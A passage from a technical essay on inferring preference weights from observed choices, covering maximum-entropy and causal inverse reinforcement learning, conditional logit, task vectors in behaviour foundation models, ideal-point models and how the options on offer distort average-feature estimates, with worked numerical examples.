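If the person takes the first option all 100 times, there is no best weight, because a larger weight always fits better. The same problem arises with the diner in the first section, who took the hotter of two dishes on all four visits. One remedy is to require only an approximate match between the model's average and the observed one. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result by Dudík and Schapire that allowing some slack in the averages is equivalent to penalising the absolute size of the weights. With a slack of 0.05, the person who always takes the first option gets a model average of 0.95 and a weight of ln 19, or 2.94. A slack of 0.01 gives a weight of 4.60. The size of a perfectly consistent chooser's weight therefore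 depends on the slack the analyst picks, although the data determine its sign.

### The same equation in economics

Economists had been using this formula since the 1970s under the name conditional logit, which they associate with Daniel McFadden. In the logit model, a person gets a payoff of $w\cdot\phi(x) + \varepsilon_x$ from option $x$ and chooses the option with the highest payoff. The person knows the shock $\varepsilon_x$, but the observer can't see it. If the shocks are independent and follow the extreme value distribution $F(\varepsilon) = e^{-e^{-\varepsilon}}$, the probability of choosing $x$ is again $e^{w\cdot\phi(x)}$ divided by the sum over the menu. In this model, the apparent noise in the maximum-entropy account comes from reasons for choosing that the observer didn't measure.

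With a different menu $M_i$ at each choice, the log-likelihood of the record is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[w\cdot\phi(x_i) - \ln\sum_{y\in M_i}e^{w\cdot\phi(y)}\right]$$

The person's choices $x_i$ enter only through the sum of their features, which is $n$ times the profile. So if the logit model is true and we know the menus, the profile is a sufficient statistic for the weights, and the full record of choices would add no information about them. This is the strongest argument for working with averages. But even if the logit model is true, the profile alone isn't enough to estimate the weights, because the second term depends on the menus.

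If the model is false, it can still match the average. Suppose the canteen diner never orders the mildest curry and splits 200 orders equally between the other two. The fitted logit model reproduces the average exactly but predicts about 23 orders of the mildest curry. The observer needs the full record of orders to detect this error, even though the average alone would be enough if the model were true.

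The size of a weight also depends on the assumed shocks. If they are normal with a variance of 1 instead of extreme value, the 80 choices in 100 give a weight of 1.19 instead of 1.39. O'Briant (2024), in *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows that under a third assumption, common in machine learning, the choices don't determine the size at all. This assumption is that the agent follows its best policy most of the time and otherwise moves at random. In the example, a person who moves at random 40 percent of the time takes the preferred option with probability 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. Any positive weight fits that equally well, since random moves are just as likely when more is at stake. Logit shocks identify the size of the weight because they make large mistakes rarer than small ones.

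O'Briant then added such preference shocks to Abbeel and Ng's projection method. As the method's weights shrank towards zero, the simulated agent started wandering at random, a version of the courier's problem, so O'Briant rescaled the weights in every round. On small grids, the modified method was slightly less accurate than the standard econometric method but up to 27 times faster.

That standard method, the nested fixed point algorithm, comes from John Rust's 1987 work on when to replace the engines of city buses. Replacing an engine today changes later choices, so Rust extended the logit model to sequences of choices. According to O'Briant, Rust couldn't estimate the demand for engines by regression because their prices had barely changed. Rust's algorithm starts with a guess at the payoffs, solves the decision problem, compares the resulting choice probabilities with the recorded choices,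 and improves the guess.

Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, proved that Rust's method is equivalent to the causal form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning when rewards are linear in the features. Both methods have the same policy and the same gradient, which is the expert's expected feature totals minus the model's. So researchers who wanted to assume as little as possible arrived at the same estimate as researchers who assumed a particular distribution of hidden shocks. This agreement is reassuring about the algebra, but it gives us no extra reason to think that people choose this way, because both derivations lead to the same model, which the data could still refute.

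### Twenty-five taxi drivers

For a route through a city, $\phi$ is the sum of the features along the path, and the maximum-entropy model gives each path a probability proportional to $e^{w\cdot\phi}$. A city has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the averages by working backwards from the destination. At each junction they add up the exponentiated rewards of every route onward and convert these sums into a probability for each turn. They then work forwards to calculate each road's expected use under the model.

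Treating whole paths as the options changes the predicted probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that applies the logit formula at each junction, to the value of the best continuation, gives half to the separate route and a quarter to each of the others. This second model can also give the same routes different probabilities on the journey back from B to A.

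Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh. The drivers covered more than 100,000 miles in over 3,000 hours of driving during a 12-week period. The team split the records into about 13,000 trips and dropped roughly 30 percent as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403 trips. The road network had over 300,000 segments and 900,000 possible transitions between them. Each path had 22 features: the miles on each kind of road, at each speed level and with each number of lanes, and the number of turns of each type.

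Each model received the start and the destination and predicted the route between them.

| Model | Share of route distance predicted | Routes at least 90% correct | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by road speed | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Junction by junction | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Junction by junction, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
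| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum-margin model struggles when drivers are inconsistent and no weights make their routes clearly better than the alternatives. Maximum entropy came first on every measure, and Ziebart and colleagues report that the improvements are statistically significant. On predicted distance, though, it was only about one percentage point ahead of the next best model. The larger gain was in probabilities. If the logarithms are natural ones, it gave the drivers' routes nearly three times the probability that the junction model gave them, on a geometric average. (The text of the paper describes this score as measured on training paths, and the table's caption as measured on withheld ones.)

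The fitted weights looked sensible once the researchers converted them into seconds. For example, every road segment carried a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds, which counts against routes made up of many short roads. But the weights describe 25 drivers pooled together, and the experiment tested only how well they predict routes, with no independent measure of what any driver wanted.

### When outcomes are random

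On a map, a left turn always leads to the same road. In many other tasks, an action's outcome depends partly on chance, and the simple path formula then gives wrong results.

Suppose money is the only feature, and a courier with a weight of 1 on it can take a safe road that pays £1 or try a shortcut. Half the time the shortcut pays £3, and half the time the parcel is late and the courier loses £3. On average the shortcut pays nothing. Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 approximation for random environments multiplies each path's exponentiated reward by the probability of its random events:

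| Path | Calculation | Share in the path model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe road | $e^{1} = 2.72$ | 21.3% |
| Shortcut, on time | $0.5\,e^{3} = 10.04$ | 78.5% |
| Shortcut, late | $0.5\,e^{-3} = 0.02$ | 0.2% |

The model predicts that the courier takes the shortcut 79 percent of the time, although the safe road has a higher average reward. It also predicts that the shortcut succeeds almost every time, when the true rate is one in two. The formula raises the probability of a good outcome by the same factor whether the outcome comes from luck or from a good decision.

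Gleave and Toyer trace the fault to the kind of entropy involved. The entropy of a whole trajectory is the sum of two parts, one from the agent's choices and one from the environment's randomness. Maximising the sum favours actions with uncertain outcomes simply because they are uncertain. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, keep only the first part. With $H(A_t \mid S_t)$ for the entropy of the action at step $t$ given the state the agent is in, the causal entropy is

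$$\sum_{t}\gamma^t H(A_t \mid S_t)$$

"Causal" means that each action depends only on what the agent knows at the time, and not on how things turn out afterwards. Maximising this quantity subject to the same match of averages gives a policy $\pi(a\mid s) = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$, where

$$Q(s,a) = w\cdot\phi(s,a) + \gamma\,E\left[V(s')\right], \qquad V(s) = \ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. These are the ordinary planning equations, except that a smoothed maximum over actions replaces the strict one. The average over random outcomes now comes before the exponential. For the courier, $Q$ is 1 for the safe road and 0 for the shortcut, so the causal model gives the safe road a probability of 73 percent. When nothing is random, the two models give the same probabilities.

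An observer who makes this mistake infers the wrong weights. A courier who follows the causal model with a weight of 1 on money earns £0.73 a trip on average. The path model fits that average perfectly with a weight of about 0.05, so the observer would conclude that the courier hardly cares about money.

The causal model removes this error but not the error due to chance in a small sample. Suppose the courier makes 100 trips, 73 by the safe road and 27 by the shortcut, and 17 of the shortcuts succeed. The average is then £0.94, and a causal model that matches it has a weight of 2.75. Fitting the model to the choices instead gives a weight of 0.99. Gleave and Toyer prove that matching the average and maximising the likelihood of the choices are equivalent, but their proof requires the recorded outcomes to match the true probabilities, and with only 27 shortcuts they may not. In a random environment,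 it is therefore safer to count the agent's choices and average over their possible outcomes than to average the recorded outcomes.

The causal version replaced the 2008 approximation for random environments. Neural networks have since replaced hand-made lists like the 22 road features in much of this work. Gleave and Toyer describe three such methods. Maximum Entropy Deep IRL learned rewards from the pixels of simple grid worlds, and the later Guided Cost Learning and Adversarial IRL learned them for simulated robots with continuous movements. The two later methods build on the simpler path formula because it is easier to approximate when the observer has no model of the environment. Once the reward is a neural network, the maximum-entropy argument for matching a fixed list of averages no longer applies. Fitting by maximum likelihood still works well in practice, but a single profile of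 average features no longer summarizes the data.

### Weights for a model that has already done the planning

All these methods have to solve a new planning problem whenever the weights change. A behaviour foundation model does the planning in advance. From recorded movements through an environment, with no rewards attached, it learns a feature vector $\phi(s)$ for every state and a family of policies $\pi_z$, one for each vector $z$. Training pushes each $\pi_z$ towards the best policy for the reward $\phi(s)\cdot z$. The model also learns the feature expectation that follows each action, and $\pi_z$ picks the action whose feature expectation has the largest dot product with $z$.

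The vector $z$, which researchers call a task vector, is a set of preference weights on learned features. Given the right $z$, the model can act without further training. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model to control a humanoid body and reports results competitive with methods built for single tasks. However, the learned features have no names, so an observer can't read a task vector the way we could read the taxi drivers' price list.

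Most systems infer $z$ from rewards. Someone supplies the reward $r(s)$ for a sample of states, and least squares finds the weights that reproduce those rewards with the smallest total squared error:

$$z = E\left[\phi(s)\phi(s)^\top\right]^{-1}E\left[\phi(s)\,r(s)\right]$$

Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, infer it from demonstrations instead. Their model learns a vector $B(s)$ for each state and uses the rescaled features $\phi(s) = C^{-1}B(s)$, where $C$ is the average of $B(s)B(s)^\top$ over the training data. With these features the least-squares formula shrinks to $z = E[r(s)B(s)]$. As a reward, they take the ratio of how often the expert visited a state to how often the training data did. The training frequencies cancel, and what remains is

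$$z = E_{\text{expert}}\left[B(s)\right]$$

The task vector is the plain average of the features $B$ over the states that the expert visited, and the model uses it directly as a set of weights. This average describes what the expert got rather than what it wanted, but the rescaling by $C$ corrects for how common each state was in the training data. Suppose there are only two rooms, a corridor and a kitchen, and each entry of $B$ marks one of them. In the training data, 90 percent of the time is spent in the corridor and 10 percent in the kitchen. The expert spent 80 percent of its time in the corridor and 20 percent in the kitchen, so the task vector is (0.8, 0.2). Dividing by the training frequencies gives implied rewards of 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 for the corridor and 0.2/0.1 = 2 for the kitchen. The expert therefore appears to seek the kitchen, relative to the behaviour in the training data, even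 though it spent most of its time in the corridor. A different training set could reverse that conclusion without any change in the expert.

Pirotta and colleagues also built a version that does proper feature matching. It searches for the $z$ whose policy has the same feature expectations as the expert from each state in the demonstration. They match state by state because averaging over starting states can hide differences in behaviour. For example, if there are two states, an agent that always switches and an agent that never moves both spend equal time in each state, averaged over the two starting states.

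They tested the methods on 21 simulated tasks, such as moving through a maze and making a four-legged robot run, using one demonstration per task. The score is the learner's total reward as a percentage of the expert's.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Profile as task vector | 68.8 |
| Feature matching | 50.9 |
| Copying the expert's actions, with the foundation model | 68.2 |
| Chasing the expert's position ten steps ahead | 76.6 |
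| Best method trained from scratch for each task | 70.0 |

The simple average did almost as well as the best method trained from scratch, and it took under five seconds instead of about seven hours. Feature matching started from the averaged vector, but its extra fitting lowered the score on average, possibly because matching depends on learned feature expectations, which contain errors. The simple average doesn't need them to find $z$. Chasing the expert's future positions scored highest, but it can only replay one trajectory and gives no weights. The scores don't measure whether $z$ captured the expert's real reward.

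### What is wrong with the simple estimate

Least squares treats an error on a dull state as seriously as an error of the same size on an important one, and most states are dull. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, argue that this can put the rewards in the wrong order. For a small example, take one learned feature and 100 states. In 99 of them the feature is 2 and the reward is 1. In the last one, the goal, the feature is 1 and the reward is 10. Least squares gives

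$$z = \frac{99\times2\times1 + 1\times1\times10}{99\times4+1} = \frac{208}{397} \approx 0.52$$

The reconstructed reward is 1.05 for an ordinary state and 0.52 for the goal, so the policy for this $z$ stays away from the goal. With $z = -1$, the reconstructed rewards are −2 for an ordinary state and −1 for the goal. Both are much further from the true rewards, but the goal's is higher, so the policy heads for it.

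Tu and colleagues prove that the reward lost through a bad $z$ is at most the largest error in the reconstructed reward multiplied by the difference between the states that the retrieved policy visits and those that the best policy visits. Least squares reduces only the reward error. Their method starts from the least-squares answer and adjusts $z$ to widen the gap between high-reward and low-reward states, with a penalty for moving too far. It improved results on 18 of 20 tasks in one set of benchmarks with dense rewards and 42 of 45 in another. With Pirotta and colleagues' type of features, the success rate rose from 77.5 to 88.8 percent on one maze task but fell from 51.5 to 45.7 percent on another. The method assumes that keeping rewards in the right order keeps behaviour close to the best policy, which Tu and colleagues present as an observation, not a theorem.

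They infer $z$ from known rewards in this analysis, but the criticism applies to inferring it from demonstrations too. The averaged-feature formula is also a least-squares fit, to the ratio between how often the expert visits each state and how often that state appears in the training data. If the expert spends most of its time in a few states that are rare in the data, this ratio has sharp peaks that least squares fits poorly.

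A better rule for fitting $z$ can't help if no $z$ represents the reward. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) trained features to predict the next state and found that the features of different states became more alike during training. This shrinks the set of rewards that weighted sums of the features can express. Adding a penalty that keeps the features diverse made the method competitive with more complicated ones. The method with this penalty also worked on training data that covered little of the environment, where earlier methods did poorly.

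The rewards may also be hard to collect, since least squares needs a sample of states, each labelled with a reward. In *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) have the agent infer the task from rewards it collects while acting. Their program keeps a set of task vectors that fit the rewards so far, follows the most promising one, and narrows the set after each step. On standard simulated control tasks, it identified the task within a handful of episodes. In theory, its average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero if the reward is linear in the features up to random noise and the foundation model is perfectly trained.

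Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, also keep adjusting the task vector after the first estimate, and Jajoo and colleagues put the improvement at 10 to 40 percent. Both approaches need an environment that gives rewards while the agent practises. An observer who has only a recording of someone else's choices doesn't get these rewards.

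## Reading the average as a target

A preference weight describes a direction, so if a diner's weight on spiciness is positive, no dish is ever too spicy. Many preferences don't work like that. People want some salt in their soup, but not as much as possible.

Suppose two people visit the restaurant from the first section and see the same four menus. Ana always wants more heat, and Ben wants a dish with heat as close to 5 as possible. The last row adds a fifth menu.

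| Dishes on offer | Ana takes | Ben takes | Midpoint of the two dishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 and 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 3 and 6 | 6 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 0 and 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 5 and 9 | 9 | 5 | 7 |

Ana and Ben part ways only when the restaurant offers a 5 and a 9.

Ben's choices narrow his target only to a range, and we can find that range from the midpoints without using his average of 5. Someone with a target takes the nearer dish, which is the one on the target's side of the midpoint. Ben took the hotter dish on all of the first four menus, so his target is above 4.5. Those four orders fit a target of 4.6, 5 or 60. A person with a target of 60, in a restaurant that serves nothing above 10, orders exactly like Ana. The fifth order puts Ben's target below 7, so it could be anywhere between 4.5 and 7.

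### The ideal-point model

The psychologist Clyde Coombs turned this idea into a model of choice in the 1950s. Each person has an ideal point $t$ in feature space, and likes an option less the further it is from that point. With several features, the usual distance is the straight-line one:

$$d(x,t) = \sqrt{\sum_j\left(\phi_j(x)-t_j\right)^2}$$

Coombs started with a single feature, and Bennett and Hays extended the model to several. The one-feature model restricts how someone can rank the options. There are 24 ways to rank four dishes with spiciness 0, 4, 6 and 9, but the model allows only seven, because the ranking changes only when the target passes one of the six midpoints between two dishes. Ana's ranking (9, 6, 4, 0) is one of the seven and fits any target above 7.5. Someone who likes the 0 and the 9 best can't have a target on this scale. *Ranking patterns of the unfolding model and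 arrangements* notes that restricting the rankings also rules out voting cycles, where majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

With more features, each choice between two options puts the target on one side of a flat boundary halfway between them. In *As you like it*, Massimino and Davenport (2018) worked out how many such choices an observer needs. If the options come at random from a bell curve of the right width and the person never makes a mistake, the number grows roughly in proportion to the number of features divided by the error we accept, so halving the error takes about twice as many choices. If the curve is too narrow, almost all the boundaries pass near the middle, and we can't tell how far out the target is. If it is too wide, many boundaries miss the region where the target could be.

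People make mistakes, so *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* (2019) models the probability of each choice as a function of the distances. A single order then makes some targets less likely without ruling any out.

How different are a target and a direction? Squaring the distance and multiplying it out gives

$$-\|\phi(x)-t\|^2 = 2\,t\cdot\phi(x) - \|\phi(x)\|^2 - \|t\|^2$$

The last term is the same for every option. If $t$ is very far away, the first term outweighs the second, and the ranking approaches that of a weighted sum with weights proportional to $t$. For this reason, researchers have often described "more is better" as an ideal point at infinity. In *VIPSCAL*, Van Deun, Groenen and Delbeke (2005) fitted a model to 39 staff members' rankings of ten psychology journals and expected to replace the most distant ideal points with directions. But they could not replace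 all of them, because a distant point that is not infinitely far away often gives a different ranking from the matching direction.

### When the average is the target

Ecologists have long used a plain average to estimate how acidic a lake once was. They identify the diatoms (single-celled algae) preserved in its sediment and average the indicator values of the species present. A species' indicator value is roughly the acidity that suits it best. In *Weighted Averaging of Species Indicator Values*, ter Braak and Barendregt (1984) asked when this average converges on the lake's true acidity. Their argument also applies to choices if we treat the lake's acidity as the target, the species as options, and a species' presence as the agent accepting that option.

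Let $h(x)$ be how common dishes of spiciness $x$ are, and let $a(e)$ be the probability that the diner accepts a dish whose spiciness is $e$ above the target. The average spiciness of the accepted dishes is then

$$t + \frac{\int e\,h(t+e)\,a(e)\,de}{\int h(t+e)\,a(e)\,de}$$

The fraction is the diner's average error. It is zero if dishes at equal distances above and below the target are equally common and the diner accepts them equally often. An observer who doesn't know the target needs a stronger condition. Ter Braak and Barendregt conclude that, for practical purposes, the options must be spread evenly along the whole scale.

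If a diner accepts dishes that are too mild more readily than dishes that are too hot, the average spiciness of their choices will be below their target, even when the dishes on offer are evenly spread. The average will also be too low if the restaurant mostly serves mild food. The method fails completely for Ana because her chance of accepting a dish keeps rising with its spiciness. She has no target for the average to converge on, and her average goes up each time the kitchen adds a hotter dish.

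Ben's first four menus don't meet the conditions either. Of the eight dishes, five were milder than 5 and only one was hotter, so his average matched his target by luck.

Ter Braak and Barendregt show that the average is as precise as maximum likelihood in large samples when the options are evenly spaced and the acceptance curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. In their simulations, ten species were enough for the two methods to do equally well. The average is less efficient when some species tolerate a wider range of conditions than others. With two groups of species, one twice as tolerant as the other, its efficiency falls to about 0.6, so it needs about 1.7 times as much data as maximum likelihood for the same precision. Giving more weight to the less tolerant species solves this.

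### Adding the square of the feature

We can also fit a target directly, with the methods of the previous section. Suppose Ben's reward for a dish of spiciness $x$ is $-c(x-t)^2$, where $c$ is a positive number that says how much he minds missing his target. Then

$$-c(x-t)^2 = 2ct\,x - c\,x^2 - ct^2$$

The constant at the end doesn't affect his choices. What remains is a weighted sum of two features, spiciness and spiciness squared, with weights $w_1 = 2ct$ and $w_2 = -c$. The reward peaks at

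$$t = -\frac{w_1}{2w_2}$$

So a linear model can represent a target as long as its features include the square. The profile must then include the average square too. For the first four orders it becomes (5, 25.5), where 25.5 is the average of 16, 25, 36 and 25.

Here is how the fit works when Ben sometimes makes mistakes. He chooses 100 times between a 3 and a 5 and takes the 5 on 80 occasions. He also chooses 100 times between a 5 and a 9 and takes the 5 on 90. In the logit model, the logarithm of the odds equals the difference in reward:

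$$2w_1 + 16w_2 = \ln 4, \qquad -4w_1 - 56w_2 = \ln 9$$

The numbers multiplying $w_2$ are differences of squares, 25 − 9 and 25 − 81. The solution is $w_1 = 2.35$ and $w_2 = -0.207$, which puts the peak at 5.67. But the average spiciness of the 200 dishes is exactly 5, so an observer who used the average would place the target two thirds of a point too low.

With only the choices between 3 and 5, we would have one equation and two unknowns. Weights of 0.69 and 0, which describe somebody like Ana, fit those choices perfectly, and so do weights of 8.69 and −1, which describe somebody with a target of 4.35. The observer needs some menus with one option below the peak and another further above it, so that someone with a target turns down the higher option and someone who wants more takes it. The menu of 3 and 6 has a dish on each side of 5, but it doesn't distinguish Ana from Ben because the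 6 is closer to 5 and both of them take it.

Cooper and Nakanishi (1983), in *Two logit models for external analysis of preferences*, used this approach to test whether people have a target at all. If the weights on the squared terms are zero, the ideal-point model reduces to "more is better", so a standard statistical test can show whether the squared terms improve the fit. They tried the test on two older datasets where the answer seemed obvious.

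In the first, 143 employees compared nine pay plans that differed in salary, holiday and pension contributions. Adding the squares raised the share of variance explained from 83 to 88 percent. This improvement narrowly missed significance at the 5 percent level, with a test statistic of 3.0 against a threshold of about 3.1. In the second, people tasted canned green beans with different amounts of salt and sugar in the brine. Adding the squares raised the share from 24 to 40 percent, a highly significant improvement. The tasters also tended to prefer whichever sample they tried first, and the fit improved again when Cooper and Nakanishi estimated a separate ideal point for each tasting order. So even for salt and sugar, the fitted target depends partly on the order in which the samples are served.

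The weight on a squared feature can also be positive. The formula $-w_1/(2w_2)$ then gives the worst level of that feature, and the person likes options better the further they are from it. With two features, a person can have a best level of one and a worst level of the other.

All this requires estimating more weights. The ideal sweetness of a coffee may depend on its strength, and to allow for that we need products of features as well as squares. *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* (Xu and Davenport, 2020) estimates the ideal point and these interactions together from choices between pairs. For the 15 features of the driving simulator, a full model of this kind has 135 weights instead of 15.

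### Can learning programs find a target?

Cao, Nock and Davis (2026), in *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, generated choices from five known rules and tested how well four learning methods could predict them. Each simulated person chose between two options with randomly drawn attributes. The rules were:

- a weighted sum of the attributes
- a weighted sum after passing each attribute through a rising curve
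- an ideal point
- a rule that decides on the most important attribute where the options differ noticeably
- a model in which evidence for each option builds up over time

The learners were a linear logit model, a generalised additive model (which fits a smooth curve to each attribute and adds the curves together), a neural network and a Gaussian process, which can fit almost any smooth function. Cao and colleagues varied the number of attributes, the number of training choices and how consistently the simulated people followed their rule. They tested every learner on 1,500 new choices and repeated each simulation ten times.

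Consistent choices ought to be easier to learn from. The table shows how much each learner's error score fell as the choices went from random to nearly deterministic. It leaves out the rule based on noticeable differences, which has no adjustable randomness.

| Rule behind the choices | Linear logit | Additive model | Neural network | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 54% | 55% | 54% | 48% |
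| Rising curve | 47% | 49% | 46% | 43% |
| Ideal point | 0% | 7% | 0% | 5% |
| Build-up of evidence | 32% | 34% | 31% | 31% |

Under the ideal-point rule, the linear model and the neural network gained nothing from greater consistency, and the two other learners gained a little. When training data were scarce, the Gaussian process did best on this rule, with an average score of 2,056. By the study's formula, assigning every test choice a probability of one half would score about 2,109, so even the best learner was barely better than chance.

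Much of this comes from Cao and colleagues putting the target in the middle of each attribute's range. A person with a target there picks options above it as often as options below it. The chosen options then have the same average as the rejected ones, and the linear weights are near zero however consistent the person is. A central target also makes preferences weak. On a scale from 0 to 1, no option can be more than 0.5 from the target, so squared distances differ by at most 0.25, whereas the attributes themselves can differ by 1. Cao and colleagues attribute the poor scores to weak preferences. They didn't test a logit model with squared attributes, which would have had exactly the right form.

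As printed, the ideal-point rule also lacks the minus sign that would make distant options worse, so with positive weights the simulated people would prefer options farther from their ideal. The coefficient that controls consistency is placed so that setting it to zero would make everyone always choose the right-hand option, although the study describes choices at that setting as random. The code may well differ from the text, but I would not rely on the exact scores.

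The plain average also has a weakness when the target is central. If an attribute ranges from 0 to 1 and the target is 0.5, a person who always picks the nearer of two random options has an average of 0.5, but so does a person who picks at random or one who always picks the further option. Their average squared distances from 0.5 differ, at 0.042 for the person who picks the nearer option, 0.083 for the random chooser and 0.125 for the person who picks the further option.

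Cao and colleagues also tested the learners on real choices from a survey, in which 822 people each made 16 choices between energy policies that differed in the mix of power sources, the monthly bill, climate emissions and pollution. The learners trained on ten of each person's choices and predicted the other six. The linear model and the neural network most often got five or six right, though the linear model was badly overconfident. The linear model probably did well because most people presumably want lower bills and less pollution, and a direction describes that preference well. Nobody knows which rule the respondents were following, so we can't tell from the survey whether any learner found it.

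### Wanting an average

Ben wants each dish to be close to 5, while Carla wants her dishes to average 5 over the week. If her first three dishes averaged 6, she orders a 2 next, because that brings the average of the four down to 5. Ben would still order a 5. A reward for single dishes can't describe Carla's goal unless the features include what she has already eaten.

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, give a general account of goals like Carla's. They define an experience as a sequence of actions and observations, and a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. Maximising expected reward is one such goal, and hitting a certain average is another. All the distributions that serve the goal equally well form one class. The agent changes its policy to reduce its distance from the class it wants to reach:

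$$\min_{P\in S}\sum_h P(h)\ln\frac{P(h)}{P_\pi(h)}$$

Here $S$ is the desired class, $h$ is an experience and $P_\pi$ is the distribution that the current policy produces. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Amir and colleagues choose it because the probability that a long run of the policy looks like a member of $S$ shrinks exponentially at this rate.

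The worked example is a gambling machine with two levers. The left lever wins 80 percent of the time and the right lever 20 percent, and the agent wants an expected win rate of 60 percent. It starts by pulling each lever half the time, which wins 50 percent. The nearest distribution with 60 percent wins makes wins more common but leaves each lever's share of the wins and of the losses unchanged. The left lever produced 80 percent of the wins and 20 percent of the losses, so its share of pulls in that distribution is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. The agent moves towards pulling the left lever 56 percent of the time, then recalculates. It settles at pulling the left lever two thirds of the time, which wins 60 percent.

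Amir and colleagues show that the best policy in this example pulls each lever with the same frequency as in the nearest goal distribution. They call this probability matching and point out that people do something similar in repeated choices between two options. The term usually means choosing each option in proportion to how often it wins, which here would be 80 percent left and 20 percent right. Their agent would do that only if it wanted to win 68 percent of the time. So the example gives a reason why someone might keep choosing a worse option, but it doesn't explain why the share of choices each option gets should equal its win rate.

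An observer who fits a logit model to this agent sees two left pulls for every right one and infers a weight of 1.16 on winning. The agent then looks like somebody who likes to win and makes a mistake a third of the time. We can test whether it instead wants to win 60 percent of the time by improving the machine so that the left lever always wins and the right one wins 40 percent of the time. The difference between the levers is still 60 percentage points, so the logit model still predicts two thirds left pulls, which would raise the win rate to 80 percent. An agent that wants to win 60 percent of the time will pull the left lever only a third of the time, which keeps its win rate at 60 percent. In general, an agent that wants a particular average changes its choices to restore it when circumstances change, while an average that is only a by-product of what the agent wants will shift.

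A feature-matching program differs from the person it imitates in the same way. The "nice" driver in Abbeel and Ng's simulator spent 6.6 percent of the time off the road on the right, presumably to get around other cars. On an empty motorway, the driver would have no reason to do this, but a program told to match the same profile would still have to spend 6.6 percent of its time off the road.

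## How the options on offer shift the average

The "nice" driver's time off the road reflects the traffic as well as the driver. Every profile depends on both the agent's preferences and availability, which is how often options with given features are on offer, regardless of what the agent wants. An observer who knows the availability can often separate the two.

### A target of 8 and an average of 6

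Ter Braak and Barendregt showed that a plain average misses the target when options are more common on one side of it. With two bell curves, we can calculate the size of the miss. Suppose the spiciness of a restaurant's dishes follows a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$:

$$h(x) \propto e^{-(x-m)^2/2s^2}$$

A waiter brings out dishes one at a time, and the diner accepts a dish of spiciness $x$ with probability

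$$a(x) = e^{-(x-t)^2/2b^2}$$

Here $t$ is the diner's target and $b^2$ is the diner's tolerance. A diner with a large $b^2$ often accepts dishes far from the target.

How common a dish is among the accepted ones depends on how often the waiter brings it and how often the diner says yes, so we multiply the two curves. Adding the exponents and completing the square gives another normal curve, with mean and variance

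$$\bar\phi = \frac{t/b^2 + m/s^2}{1/b^2 + 1/s^2}, \qquad v^2 = \frac{1}{1/b^2 + 1/s^2}$$

The profile $\bar\phi$ is therefore the average of the diner's target and the middle of the menu, each weighted by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. With a target of $t = 8$, a menu centered on $m = 4$ and equal variances, the profile is 6, which matches neither.

In the next table, only the diner's tolerance changes. The target stays at 8, and the menu's mean and variance both stay at 4.

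| Tolerance $b^2$ | Average of accepted dishes | Variance of accepted dishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 4.8 | 3.2 |

Knowing the menu is not enough to recover the target from the average, because a diner with a target of 6.5 and a tolerance of 1 also averages 6. But that diner's choices have a variance of 0.8 instead of 2. If we use the variance to eliminate the tolerance, we get

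$$t = \frac{s^2\bar\phi - v^2 m}{s^2 - v^2}$$

For the first diner this is (4 × 6 − 2 × 4)/(4 − 2) = 8, and for the second it is (4 × 6 − 0.8 × 4)/(4 − 0.8) = 6.5. So the observer needs the mean and variance of the dishes on offer as well as those of the dishes the diner accepted.

The correction works badly for a diner who accepts almost anything. With a tolerance of 36, the average is 4.4 and the variance is 3.6, so the denominator is only 0.4. An error of 0.1 in the average moves the estimated target by one point.

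Someone like Ana, who always wants more heat, has no target to recover. If her chance of accepting a dish is proportional to $e^{wx}$, the accepted dishes have a mean of $m + ws^2$ and the same variance as the menu. With $w = 0.5$, her choices also average 6, but their variance is 4, the same as the menu's. The denominator is therefore zero, which fits an ideal point at infinity.

These formulas assume that the diner judges dishes one at a time, or chooses by the logit rule from a very long menu. On short menus, the average is closer to the middle of what is on offer. If the menu has only one dish and the diner has to take it, the average is 4 whatever the target. With two dishes, it is between 4 and 6. An observer who has a record of each menu should therefore fit the choices menu by menu, as the conditional logit model does.

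### One more option without the feature

Adding a single option is enough to change a profile. In the earlier example, a person chose between an option with some feature and an option without it, and took the one with the feature 80 times in 100. The fitted weight was ln 4, or 1.39. Now suppose we add a second option without the feature. The logit model's probability for the option with the feature becomes

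$$\frac{e^w}{e^w + 2} = \frac{4}{6} \approx 0.67$$

The expected average falls from 0.8 to 0.67, although the person likes the feature as much as before. An observer who doesn't know about the third option would infer a weight of ln 2, or 0.69, which is half the true value. If four options lacked the feature, the person would choose the one that has it only half the time, and an observer who knew about only one of the four would infer that the person doesn't care about the feature.

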